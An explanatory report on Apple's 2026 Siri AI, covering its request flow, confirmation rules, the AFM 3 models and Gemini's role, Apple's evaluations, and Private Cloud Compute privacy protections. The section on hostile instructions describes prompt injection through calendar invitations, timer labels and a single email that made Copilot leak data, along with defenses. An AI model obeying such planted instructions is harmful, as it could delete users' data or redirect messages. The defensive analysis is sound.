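1. The user opens the text and asks, "What should I bring to this?" Speech recognition turns the question into text. The orchestrator adds the message on the screen, so the model can tell that "this" means the potluck.
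2. The orchestrator chooses a model. If friends have mentioned their dishes in other conversations, the Spotlight index can find those messages, even if none of them contains the word "potluck".
3. The model suggests some dishes. The user likes the idea of a peach cobbler and asks for a recipe, so Siri AI gets information from the web and a model on Private Cloud Compute writes the answer.
4. The user says, "Save that in Notes." The model knows from the conversation that "that" is the recipe. It picks the action for creating a note from the App Toolbox and fills in the title and text.
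5. The system checks whether the action is risky enough to require the user's confirmation. If not, Notes creates the note, and Siri reports that it is done.

Mike Rockwell gave journalists a similar demonstration, Tom's Guide reported. He asked what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch, and Siri collected the answers from separate text messages. He then asked which drinks would go with the food. Siri AI combined personal messages with information from the web, though the people who built it were running the demonstration. The published account does not mention a recipe or the Notes app, so it doesn't show whether Siri can do the last two steps.

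### When Siri AI asks first

Apple has not published a fixed list of actions that require confirmation. The system estimates the risk each time from what the action could do and the current situation. Deleting something, sending data to someone else and changing shared content count as riskier than changing something private. If the user declines, the action does not run.

In another talk for developers, Apple (2026) gave examples from a sample calendar app. Siri can ask for confirmation before canceling an event, and it may ask before changing a lunch with other attendees. It might not ask if the event belongs only to the user. Siri treats an app's content as private by default, so developers have to label anything that users have shared or made public. If a developer doesn't label a shared event, Siri could change it without asking.

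Sending a message can involve a check too. In the keynote, a presenter asked Siri to invite a group chat to a World Cup party and include the menu they had just planned. Siri prepared the message, and he read it before sending it. Apple requires developers who let Siri send messages from their apps to let it prepare drafts too. But in the App Schemas talk, Siri sent a message that the user had dictated word for word, without opening the app, and the presenter did not mention confirmation. If the difference is deliberate, it would make sense, because people need to check a message Siri wrote more than one they dictated.

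People can also talk to Siri while the phone is locked, so a thief could try to give it commands. Apple therefore requires users to unlock the device before Siri carries out some sensitive actions. Developers can make this rule stricter for their own apps, but they cannot go below Apple's minimum.

### Hostile instructions in messages and web pages

Apple devoted a talk at the 2026 conference, *Secure your app*, to prompt injection, which Simon Willison had suspected was behind the 2025 delay. *Secure your app* cited Willison's work, called a solution "an active research area" and advised developers to find out how exposed their apps were and reduce the risk.

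Their example was a calendar event containing instructions to delete the user's data. Anyone can send a calendar invitation, so a model that reads the calendar also reads text from strangers. Hidden instructions might change the details of something the user requested, such as who receives a message, or cause an action the user never requested.

Apple's engineers suggested removing sensitive details before the model receives them and marking outside text as untrusted. They warned that an attacker might get around the marking, so they recommended starting with safeguards in ordinary program code, such as confirmations and unlocking, which work the same way every time. They said Apple used some of these methods in Siri AI but didn't specify which.

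The engineers also pointed out that seemingly harmless actions can be risky. For example, an attacker could use a timer's label to store instructions that Siri reads later. The recipe in the potluck example could raise the same problem, since it comes from the web and ends up in a note that Siri can search. By this reasoning, Siri might sometimes have to ask before saving a recipe. But frequent questions would be annoying, and people who get too many tend to approve them without reading.

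Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a precedent from 2025, when researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known attack. Natalie Shapira, a security researcher at Northeastern University, told the magazine that the difficulty is the chain of permissions that connects a model to many apps. Siri AI has this kind of access, and as of June 2026 no independent researchers had tested how well Apple's safeguards worked in everyday use.

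### How the May reports compared

Bloomberg's main claims, as MacRumors (2026), iClarified (2026) and 9to5Mac summarized them in May, mostly matched the announcement.

| Claim in May | What Apple announced on June 8 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A separate Siri app with past conversations | A dedicated app, with history synced through iCloud | Right |
| Siri in the Dynamic Island, with a swipe down to type | A swipe down from the Dynamic Island to search or start a conversation | Right |
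| A results card that expands into a chat | The same design, in a keynote demonstration | Right |
| A "Search or Ask" bar in place of Spotlight | A combined search and chat on the iPhone, without that name; Siri inside Spotlight on the iPad and Mac | Partly right |
| A button in the Siri app for uploading images and files | Questions about photos, screenshots and files selected on a Mac, but no mention of an upload button | Partly right |
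| A Siri mode in the Camera app | A Siri mode in the Camera app | Right |
| An "always-on agent" | An "assistant" that answers questions and takes actions in apps | Partly right |
| A Siri that runs partly on Google's Gemini models | Apple models "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models" | Partly right |
| A choice of keeping chats for 30 days, one year or forever | Nothing | Not mentioned |
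| A beta label, even at the public release | Release to users "as a beta" | Right |
| A menu for sending questions to rival chatbots | Nothing | Not mentioned |

None of these claims was plainly wrong. This is good evidence that Gurman's sources knew the design, though it was nearly finished by then.

Gemini earns only a "partly right" because, as Federighi stressed, Siri AI does not use the models Google provides to its own customers.

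The reports were also less accurate about how the camera mode would work than about its existence. In *Apple Plans a Siri Camera Mode and Upgraded Visual AI*, Gurman (2026) expected it to rely on outside services, but Apple said in the keynote that its own models on Private Cloud Compute would interpret the pictures. Gurman had also reported that the mode would scan nutrition labels. Apple instead promised information about the food itself, which is harder to get right from a photograph.

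Apple may have left the deletion timer out of the keynote because it did not fit the company's argument about privacy. Federighi criticized other AI companies for leaving people to protect their own privacy by "using temporary chats, deleting conversations, or even turning off entire features", and an optional timer also leaves that task largely to the user.

Apple did not say in the keynote whether iPhone users could choose Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude in Siri, and this omission is harder to interpret. Bloomberg had reported on May 28, in a passage quoted by 9to5Mac, that Apple had tested connections to both chatbots internally. Apple did announce in the keynote that programmers could use Gemini in Xcode, its software for building apps.

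## The five models behind Siri AI and Gemini's part in them

Siri AI runs on the third generation of the Apple Foundation Models (AFM 3), a family of five models. Google helped Apple make them, but Apple has described that help in only a few sentences and has said least about the most capable model. When Craig Federighi told journalists on June 8 that "the amount of the Google Assistant we use is none", he meant Google's app, its program code and its search engine.

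### What each model does

Apple introduced the family in a post on its machine-learning research site on the day of the keynote.

| Model | Main jobs | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core (3 billion parameters) | Everyday text and image tasks | On the device |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced (20 billion parameters) | Expressive voices, dictation and other on-device tasks | On the newest devices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Most server requests, with an emphasis on speed and efficiency | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips |
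| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Generating and editing images | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's chips |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Agentic tool use and complex reasoning | Private Cloud Compute, on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers |

Core is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for everything it writes. Core Advanced uses only some of its parameters at a time. It is also multimodal, so a single model can process text, images and sound. An Apple employee confirmed on the company's developer forum that the on-device model now depends on the hardware. An app that relies on it may therefore give better answers on an iPhone 17 Pro than on an iPhone 16.

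The image model powers the Image Playground app and a photo feature called Spatial Reframing. The "D" in its name presumably stands for diffusion, the usual technique for generating pictures.

Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, told journalists that the aim was to match each request to the model that gives the best response with the least delay, according to 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. Apple has not published what share of requests goes to each model, or how hard a request has to be before Cloud Pro handles it. The keynote request to compare three price quotes and draft an email about them sounds like work for Cloud Pro, unlike setting a timer.

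Apple has published sizes only for the two on-device models. The often-quoted figure of 1.2 trillion parameters comes from a report about an earlier cloud model.

### Fitting 20 billion parameters into a phone

Of the five models, Apple has best explained the design of Core Advanced, which solves a memory problem. A language model normally has to be loaded into working memory (DRAM), which is fast but scarce and shared with the operating system and every open app. Flash storage, which holds photos and apps, is much larger but much slower.

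Engineers can shrink a model through quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits each, a common choice, 20 billion parameters take up 10 GB. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* notes that the iPhones that run Core Advanced have 12 GB of memory. Loading the whole model would therefore leave about 2 GB for everything else. But Core Advanced activates only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, which take up 0.5 to 2 GB at 4 bits each.

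Many large models already activate only some of their parameters, using a design called a mixture of experts. Engineers divide much of the network into blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them must stay in memory. AFM 3 Cloud has a design of this type, and a server has enough memory to hold it. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report on the previous generation, describes the design.

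A phone could keep the experts in flash and fetch the ones each token needs, but this is slow. *Paging the Experts* (Shams, 2026) tested it on an iPhone 17 Pro Max with Qwen 3.6, an open model from Alibaba with about 35 billion parameters. The model has 40 layers and selects eight experts in each, so one token requires 320 experts, or about 566 MB of data if none is already in memory. The phone produced roughly two to three tokens a second in short tests. Answers of 512 tokens took between four and a half minutes and a little over five.

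Keeping recently used experts in memory helped only partly. When Shams replayed recorded requests with the program's default memory budget, the needed expert was already in memory less than 40% of the time. At that rate, a phone writing ten tokens a second would have to fetch about 3.5 GB of experts every second. Apple has more resources than Shams, an independent researcher, and could probably write faster software, but that software would have to move the same data.

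Apple's solution is to choose experts for a whole prompt instead of for each token. A small dense block processes the prompt and selects a set of experts, which the device copies from flash into memory. The model uses these alongside shared experts, which are active for every request, and behaves like an ordinary small model until the next selection. Because a high proportion of the active parameters are shared, the device copies fairly little.

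Apple also wrote that the model periodically reselects its experts while it generates an answer, so "once per prompt" is a slight simplification. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) observed a new selection about every 32 tokens. Reselecting only periodically means the device reads from its flash storage far less often, but the experts may suit a new subject less well for a sentence or so, such as when an answer moves from a recipe to converting its measurements.

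Apple also sets the number of active parameters for each feature in advance. The new voices and dictation both use 1 billion, the minimum. A harder task can use more, and the device can load the additional experts without starting again.

### The research behind the design

Core Advanced builds on Instruction-Following Pruning, a technique that Hou, Chen and colleagues developed mostly at Apple and described in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025). Pruning usually means permanently removing the parts of a model that contribute least. This saves memory, but a part that is useless for writing emails may be essential for arithmetic. Hou and colleagues instead kept the full model and pruned it differently for each prompt.

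They pruned the feed-forward blocks, which contain most of a typical language model's parameters. Such a block multiplies its input *X* by a matrix *W*₁, applies a simple function σ, and multiplies the result by a second matrix *W*₂. The pruned version is:

F(*X*, *m*) = (σ(*XW*₁) ⊙ *m*) *W*₂

Here *m* is a mask, in its simplest form a list of ones and zeros, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A zero in position *i* cancels column *i* of *W*₁ and row *i* of *W*₂, so the device does not need to load either. A separate network with 302 million parameters computes the mask from the prompt and always keeps the same number of entries. The researchers trained this network and the main model together.

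In their main experiments, they cut models with 6, 9 and 12 billion parameters down to 3 billion active parameters. The table shows some results for the 9-billion-parameter model, where higher scores are better.

| Test | Ordinary 3-billion model | 9 billion, pruned to 3 billion per prompt | Ordinary 9-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (average of three tests) | 34.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 31.8 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
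| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Following open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 38.6 |

The pruned model recovered most of the full 9-billion-parameter model's advantage in coding and mathematics, but only about a third of it on open-ended instructions. That is less encouraging for an assistant, which gets many open-ended requests. Prompts about similar subjects activated similar parts of the model. Selecting parts once for a whole task, such as coding, worked almost as well as selecting them again for each prompt. This should suit features like dictation, where the task never changes.

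These results do not show how good Core Advanced is. Every model in the paper used at least a quarter of its parameters, while Core Advanced uses between a twentieth and a fifth. Hou and colleagues measured speed on graphics processors, where selecting and loading the parameters took about 0.11 seconds, but reading them from a phone's flash storage could take longer.

Simon's measurements are closer to the finished product. Apple's license forbids reverse engineering, so Simon observed the model from outside on a MacBook Pro, recording which parts of its files the computer read and how much memory and power it used. The file containing the experts took up 4.95 GB, or about 2 bits per parameter, half the size it would be at the usual 4 bits. At 2 bits, the active part would take up roughly 0.25 to 1 GB. The figure is consistent with Apple's 2025 on-device model, which the company also compressed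 to 2 bits.

Two seconds after a long request, the model and the separate safety models that screen requests held 2.0 GiB of memory. An open model of similar size, built the usual way, held about 15 GiB. Apple's claim that the design saves memory therefore seems well supported, at least on a Mac.

Apple is also looking at ways to hold entire larger models in memory. It met with PrismML, a startup that had compressed a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6 to run entirely on an iPhone 17 Pro, according to a report by The Information summarized in MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026).

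### What "Gemini-powered" means

Apple's description of Google's contribution became less specific over time. In the January 2026 joint statement, Apple and Google promised models "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In June, Apple described a deep collaboration "leveraging the technologies behind their Gemini family of models", as quoted in 9to5Google's *How the new Siri AI compares to existing Gemini features on Android* (2026). In its press release that day, Apple called the models "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". In its research post, Apple shortened this to "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and did not mention Gemini.

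Subramanya gave more detail, saying that Apple had trained Core, Core Advanced, Cloud and the image model on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". This is a form of distillation, which the agreement with Google reportedly allows. The outputs could include sample answers, reasoning, and grades for answers that Apple's models had written. Apple has not said which of these it used or how much of the training depended on them.

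Commentators drew opposite conclusions from these remarks. AppleInsider wrote that Gemini had helped only through distillation and training, and that the result was Apple's software "all the way down". Jason Cross of Macworld thought that four of the models were customized versions of Gemini and that Cloud Pro was essentially Google's standard model, probably with different training data. Ben Lovejoy endorsed Cross's analysis in 9to5Mac's *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*.

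The disagreement is about whether Apple trained its own weights (a model's parameters) with Gemini as the teacher model, or adapted Gemini's weights. Apple could call a model made either way custom-built, but "based on" more naturally describes one adapted from Gemini's weights.

The evidence suggests that the four models Subramanya grouped together were trained on Gemini's outputs rather than built from Gemini itself. He said that Gemini's outputs were used to refine them, which would be an unusual description of models that started out as Gemini. Apple also wrote that it had greatly expanded pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. That would have been largely unnecessary if Google had supplied finished weights. The designs of Core Advanced and Cloud also come from Apple research that was public before the agreement with Google.

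But Apple's wording also allows the other reading. It wrote that all its models "shared a common initial foundation" before specializing, without explaining what this foundation was. A 3-billion-parameter model and a much larger one cannot simply start from the same weights, so Apple may have meant shared data and training methods, or a larger model from which it derived the smaller ones. Apple pre-trained the models on TPUs, Google's AI chips, but this is weak evidence either way because it had also used TPUs for its 2024 models.

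Simon could measure only one trace of Google from outside, in the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Core Advanced uses the 262,144-entry vocabulary of Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download and that has the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0. A shared vocabulary would be expected if Apple had started from a Google model, but it also helps with distillation, because the smaller model can learn from the probability the larger one assigns to each possible next token as well as from the finished text. The tokenizer therefore shows that Google's influence extends beyond the servers, but does not establish where the weights came from.

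Cloud Pro is harder to classify. Subramanya left it out when he described the refinement with Gemini outputs, and said only that its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models". Cross's idea that it is essentially Google's standard model fits poorly with Federighi's denial. It could still be a Gemini model customized for Apple alone or a large Apple model distilled from Gemini.

Some reports overstate what is known about the models. The Next Web (2026) wrote that all five were distilled from Gemini and built for Apple's chips, but Apple optimized Cloud Pro for Nvidia chips. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, a DeepLearning.AI article, quoted Subramanya as saying that the models were "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", but those words are MacRumors' summary of what he said.

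"Gemini-powered" therefore fairly describes how Apple made the models, but it is misleading about what happens when someone uses Siri AI. A question to Siri goes to one of Apple's models, not to Google's chatbot. That model learned partly from Gemini or, if the request is hard enough for Cloud Pro, may be a version of Gemini. Apple could resolve most of the uncertainty by stating whether any of the five models contains weights that Google trained. It has also not disclosed which Gemini models it used, the size of the server models, or how much text they can process at once.

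### Apple's tests of its own models

Apple had its own human graders compare the new models with the previous generation. They judged how well each response followed instructions, whether it was truthful and how it was presented. In the side-by-side tests, they chose between the two models' responses to the same prompt. The last column below is the remainder, presumably ties.

| Test | Preferred the new model | Preferred the older system | Remainder |
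|---|---|---|---|
| Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% |
| Cloud, understanding images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% |
| Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% |

Excluding the remainder, Core won about two-thirds of its text comparisons and Cloud nearly nine-tenths. The older model still gave a better response than Core to almost a quarter of all the text prompts. For image understanding, Apple reported only that graders preferred the new Core more than 61% of the time when they had a preference. This figure looks larger than it should next to the others because it leaves out the cases where graders had no preference, and Apple did not say how common those were.

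The graders also scored some responses individually. Cloud scored about 36% higher than the 2025 server model for overall satisfaction and 21% higher for following instructions. Cloud Pro scored about 10% higher than Cloud for text, 14% higher for images and 14% higher in mathematics.

These are relative improvements, and Apple did not publish the underlying scores. A 10% improvement could mean a rise from 50 to 55 or from 80 to 88. Together, the two text figures put Cloud Pro about 50% above the 2025 server model. If satisfaction was a percentage and the tests were comparable, the older model satisfied the graders at most about two-thirds of the time.

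The published tests are probably a poor measure of Cloud Pro's value, because they cover single responses and Apple built the model for tasks with many steps in which it uses tools. Its lead over Cloud in those tests seems small for a model that needs special hardware in another company's data centers, but a slight advantage in reliability at each step grows over a long task.

Graders rated the voices of Core Advanced and Apple's existing speech system on a five-point scale. Core Advanced, using 1 billion active parameters, scored 4.15, and the existing system scored 3.87. The gap was larger on conversational text, such as a casual message read aloud, which is the kind of speech an assistant needs most. The scores there were 4.24 and 3.82. Apple considers a difference of 0.1 highly noticeable.

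For dictation, the graders preferred Core Advanced on all seven qualities they judged, including punctuation and the handling of "um" and other hesitations. These speech results are among the more useful ones for buyers because they compare something people will hear or see with what they already have, but they apply only to the newest devices.

Apple did not publish the number of prompts or graders or a margin of error, and it did not say whether the graders knew which model wrote each response. It tested the models in June, at what it called their "current stage of development", and planned to keep improving them during the beta period, so the versions customers received in September may have been better.

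A more serious limitation is that Apple compared its models only with other Apple models. In 2025 it had also tested them against competitors. According to The Decoder, Apple's small model then slightly outperformed Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters and came close to the 4-billion versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, but human graders found its server model well behind OpenAI's GPT-4o. Cloud's easy win over that server model in 2026 is evidence of a large improvement from a weak starting point, but it doesn't show whether Cloud is as good as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Google's own assistant.

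Apple may have left out competitors because the comparison was unflattering, or because it was saving those results for later. It promised updated evaluations and benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer". Apple (2025) released the previous year's report on July 17, less than six weeks after WWDC, but the 2026 report does not appear to have come out by early December. In late October, Simon noted that Apple also hadn't published a model card, which usually summarizes a model's design, abilities and limits, for Core Advanced.

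Simon's test is one of the few outside comparisons. On 20 mathematics problems, Core Advanced finished last of four models that ran on the same Mac, although it used about a third as much energy as the best open version tested. Twenty problems are too few for a precise ranking, but the result is consistent with Apple's developer guide to the on-device model, which lists basic math, code and logical reasoning as things to avoid and recommends the model for tasks such as summarizing and classifying text.

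A poor result in mathematics matters less for Siri AI if the orchestrator sends math questions to a server. The main claim about the server models is still Subramanya's comparison of Cloud Pro with Gemini's frontier models, and The Next Web pointed out in June that no independent benchmark had confirmed it. Outsiders should be able to test at least some of Apple's server technology, since Simon reports that apps can request a model on Private Cloud Compute.

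## How requests are kept private on Apple's and Google's servers

When a request is too hard for the models on an iPhone, Siri AI sends it to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), along with any messages, emails or other personal data it needs to answer. Until June 2026, every PCC server used Apple chips. The hardest requests now go to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers. Apple promises that neither it nor Google can read these requests. Outside researchers have tested the Apple-built system and found several flaws, none of which is known to have exposed a user's request. They have had much less chance to examine the servers at Google.

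### Why encryption alone is not enough

End-to-end encryption prevents Apple from reading a user's synced Siri history, but it cannot do the same for requests to an AI model in the cloud. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published when the company introduced the system of that name in 2024, explains that AI hardware needs unencrypted access to a request and the personal data sent with it to answer.

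Cryptographers have found partial ways around this. With homomorphic encryption, a server calculates with encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the user can read. But the security company Trail of Bits noted in its analysis *PCC* (2024) that experts still considered this method too slow for machine learning in a large cloud service.

Ordinary encryption protects a request on its way to the server but not from the company that runs the server. Apple described three weaknesses of the usual arrangement. First, outsiders cannot check a company's promise not to keep logs, and a software update might accidentally start recording requests. Second, a user's device cannot tell which software the server is running. Third, administrators need powerful access to fix outages, so one might copy users' data while backing up a broken machine, or a criminal might steal an administrator's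 password.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that cryptography cannot force a server to delete data it has already decrypted. Deletion depends on the server's software. Apple's approach is to write software that cannot keep or reveal requests, and to have the phone check that a server is running that software before sending it anything.

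### The five requirements

Apple set five requirements for PCC in 2024 and says the same five apply at Google.

- Stateless computation means that a server may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterward, even in logs.
- Enforceable guarantees are ones that the technology itself imposes. The privacy of a request must not depend on employees following a policy, or on equipment outside the protected servers.
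- No privileged runtime access means that Apple's own staff have no special way in while a server is running, even during an emergency.
- Non-targetability means that an attacker cannot pick out one person's requests. Anyone who wanted a particular user's data would have to attack the whole system, which Apple would be more likely to notice.
- Verifiable transparency means that researchers can inspect the software and confirm that it is the same software the servers run.

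Without the last requirement, users would have to take Apple's word for the other four. Non-targetability is a fallback in case another protection fails. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might read data on a single server, and tries to ensure that the attacker can't choose whose data it is.

### One request, from phone to server and back

Suppose someone asks Siri AI to compare two job offers in their email, and the system decides that a server should handle it. Apple's design post and Dittmar and colleagues' account of the protocol describe roughly this sequence:

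1. The phone already has a long-lived token, which it got by showing Apple's identity service that it was eligible to use PCC. Apple signed the token without seeing its contents, a technique called a blind signature. Apple can later confirm that the token is genuine but not whom it belongs to. The phone has exchanged it for a batch of one-time tokens, a bit like buying a strip of unmarked tickets.
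2. The phone assembles the request, including the question, the text of the two emails and the name of the model it needs.
3. A load balancer, which distributes work among servers, offers the phone a small group of PCC servers that are probably free. It has no information about who is asking, so it cannot steer a particular person to a particular machine.
4. Each server provides an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software it is running. The phone compares this with a public log of approved software and rejects any server that does not match.
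5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can decrypt it. It sends the request through a relay run by another company. The relay's operator can see the phone's internet address but not the request, and the relay hides the address from Apple.
6. A gateway checks the one-time token. A PCC server decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, runs the model and returns the answer.
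7. The server deletes the request and the answer. It also periodically clears the areas of memory that handled user data. Every time it restarts, it discards the encryption keys for its data storage, so nobody can read anything left there by mistake.

The log in step 4 contains measurements, which are short codes calculated from the software. Changing even one character of a program produces a different code. Apple can add entries to the log, but others can detect it if Apple removes or alters old ones. If Apple wrote a version of the software that secretly copied requests, phones would not send requests to servers running it unless Apple also listed that version in the public log.

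Phones can accept software listed in the log before any outsider has been able to examine it, because Apple promised to publish each version within 90 days of listing it, or when the relevant software update becomes available, whichever is sooner. A version that secretly exposed data would still leave permanent evidence in the log, which is a strong deterrent for a company that advertises privacy, but users would find out only after their data had leaked.

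Siri AI needs more than this simple sequence because conversations continue and agents use tools. Apple rewrote the contents page of its PCC Security Guide, the technical description of the system, on July 7, 2026, according to *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' policies. The new page, which ConductAtlas reproduced, lists a "Multi-Turn Agent" that keeps a connection open and has "bounded cross-request state". This suggests that a server can hold some information between messages. A conversation is hard to run otherwise, but holding information is looser than the 2024 promise that no user data would remain after a response. How much looser depends on the limits and on when the server deletes the information.

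Another chapter covers "transitive trust", in which one PCC server checks the attestation of a second server on the phone's behalf so that it can pass part of a job to that server. The phone then depends on the first server to check properly, so a flaw there could matter more than it did when one server handled everything.

### The move to Google Cloud

Apple designs the chips in its own PCC servers and wrote their operating system, which leaves out tools that administrators normally use to log in remotely. Cloud customers usually don't have this control. Their software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and the host software underneath can normally observe everything the virtual machine does.

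The industry addresses this with confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates and encrypts data while a program uses it, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published on June 8, 2026, described a combination of products from Intel, Nvidia and Google, with two more measures by Apple. The table shows which attack each part mainly addresses.

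| Part | What it does | Attack it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) | Isolates a virtual machine on the main processor and encrypts its memory | Google's host software, or someone who controls it, reading a request from memory |
| Nvidia Confidential Computing | Isolates work on the graphics processor (GPU) and encrypts data moving between components | Someone reading a request on its way to the GPU or while the model is processing it |
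| Google's Titan chip | Identifies the server and checks its start-up software | Someone altering software that runs before the operating system |
| Append-only hardware ledger | Lists all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC | Someone adding a doctored server or swapping a component |
| Two independent roots of trust | Require proof from two vendors for any component that could leak data | A flaw, a stolen key or a dishonest insider at one vendor |

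TDX and Nvidia's technology have to work together because a request passes through both kinds of processor. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) wrote for Google, in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, that the system protects the whole path from the main processor to the Blackwell GPUs, a recent Nvidia generation. Nvidia says its part includes attestation, which lets software check the GPU before releasing sensitive data to it. Getting consistent proof from two companies' chips is a separate problem. In *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, the security company CENSUS evaluated whether a virtual machine on Google Cloud could provide such proof with TDX and Nvidia's older H100.

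Titan, which handles an earlier stage, is a small, low-power chip that Google puts in its servers and network equipment, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025). It guards the flash memory that stores a server's start-up code, as Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture* describes. This matters because malicious code that starts first can interfere with everything that starts after it, including the software meant to report the problem.

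A root of trust is a piece of hardware that the rest of the proof depends on. If it is compromised, the proof can't be trusted, so Apple requires two from different companies. If someone at Google falsified the evidence from a Titan chip, the phone would still reject the server unless it also had valid evidence from another vendor's hardware. Apple has not specified which pair of vendors covers each component.

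Apple controls the PCC software at Google. Apple devices trust only versions that Apple has cryptographically approved, so Google cannot substitute its own. The two companies jointly wrote the host software underneath, which Patil and Lagar-Cavilla describe as open source. Google could presumably switch the servers off, but this would interrupt the service without revealing anyone's data.

Within the virtual machines, separate processes handle incoming network data, which an attacker might use to try to exploit a bug. The keys are in another virtual machine that does not accept outside input, so someone who broke into those processes would not automatically get the keys.

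### Objections to the Google arrangement

One objection to using Google's servers is that Apple doesn't make the hardware or run the data center. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who called the design "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem". He thinks Apple needed Google's AI and had to find a way to use it without ruining its own reputation for privacy.

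That account of the motive is probably right, but Apple's reputation also gave it a reason to do the engineering well, so the motive is little help in judging whether the protections work. Apple responds that it did more than rent confidential computing from Google. It treats every layer of software, from the firmware up, as a possible threat to users' privacy, and requires all of it to meet the same rules on transparency and administrator access.

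Using Google's hardware is a bigger concession for Apple than using Google's buildings. An audit report from the accounting firm EY shows that Apple already had some PCC servers in shared data centers, where Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC provided physical security. But those servers were Apple's. Before they went into service, Apple took detailed images of their components, sealed them with a tamper switch and checked them again on arrival, while an outside observer monitored the process. Apple's June post describes the ledger but no comparable inspection of the servers at Google.

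Sandhu also asked what would happen if a government demanded data from Google that Apple would have refused to provide. If the system works as described, Google has only encrypted requests to hand over. A government could instead order Google to tamper with a server, but it would have to defeat the attestation. Even then, it might get strangers' data, because nobody can direct a chosen person's requests to that server. Apple has not published a separate legal answer, which leaves its technical design as the only response.

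Confidential computing also has a record of side-channel flaws, which reveal secrets indirectly, for example through how long a calculation takes or through patterns in encrypted data. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that works on servers with Intel TDX, among others. They attached inexpensive equipment to the connection between the processor and its memory. The same data stored in the same place always produced the same encrypted pattern, which let them work out secret keys, including some that servers use to prove they are genuine. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The researchers showed that this could also undermine Nvidia's protections. Intel considers physical attacks of this kind outside what TDX is designed to prevent.

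Apple agrees that confidential computing is not enough by itself. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, told a conference in June that confidential computing needs to be combined with transparency, non-targetability and supply chain protection, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). He presented a scale of four levels, from ordinary cloud AI at level 0 to systems at level 3 that defend against sophisticated side channels and doctored hardware. Apple's design fits the top level, but this is not independent evidence of its security because Apple invented the scale.

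The two extra measures should help against an attack like TEE.fail, because an attacker who forged a proof from Intel hardware would also need a second vendor's proof and an entry in the ledger. They would help less if the attacker had physical access to a genuine, listed server. The attacker still could not choose whose requests that server received, which would be the main protection in that case.

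The objection that is hardest to dismiss is that some protections were missing while people were already testing Siri AI. Apple's own post said that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview. Apple did not list the missing protections or explain how much risk their absence created. It said only that this was temporary and applied to a preview. It is fair to expect some flaws in preview software, but people who tried the new Siri that summer were asking about their real emails. Apple's wording implies that the protections would be complete by the September release, though it does not quite promise this.

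In a thread on Apple's forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer asked how users could find out where PCC had processed a particular request, and whether an app for a regulated industry could keep its data in one region. Apple devices offer a report on their PCC requests, which lets users check which approved software handled a request but not choose which country it goes to.

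### What independent researchers found

Dittmar and colleagues, who worked mainly at the Hasso Plattner Institute and TU Darmstadt in Germany, published the first detailed outside study of how Apple devices use PCC. Apple had released only part of the source code, and researchers cannot compile that code into an exact copy of the program Apple ships to prove that the two match. The team therefore reverse-engineered the compiled programs on a Mac mini, turning off some of macOS's security features to watch the programs exchange data. They then confirmed the design on a special iPhone that Apple provides for security research.

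Their main finding was that the devices used the published protocol and that the server's answers did not depend on earlier requests. The second result is only weak evidence that data is deleted as promised, since a server could store requests without using them in later answers.

The problems they found were mostly in the tokens:

- A one-time token worked between two and five times when the team restored it from a backup and used it again.
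- PCC accepted tokens from two different Macs in the same request, although Apple's documentation said that it checked whether they belonged together.
- The servers skipped a signature check on the long-lived token, although the check was in the published code.
- An extra value stored with each one-time token could link it to the long-lived token, which would show that several requests came from the same device.

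The first three are mainly problems for Apple, because the tokens exist to stop people from overusing a free service. None of the three lets anyone read a request. The fourth affects privacy more directly, but an attacker would need both tokens and the extra value, and only the server that processes a request receives all three. Even then, the link would not reveal the user's name unless the request contained it.

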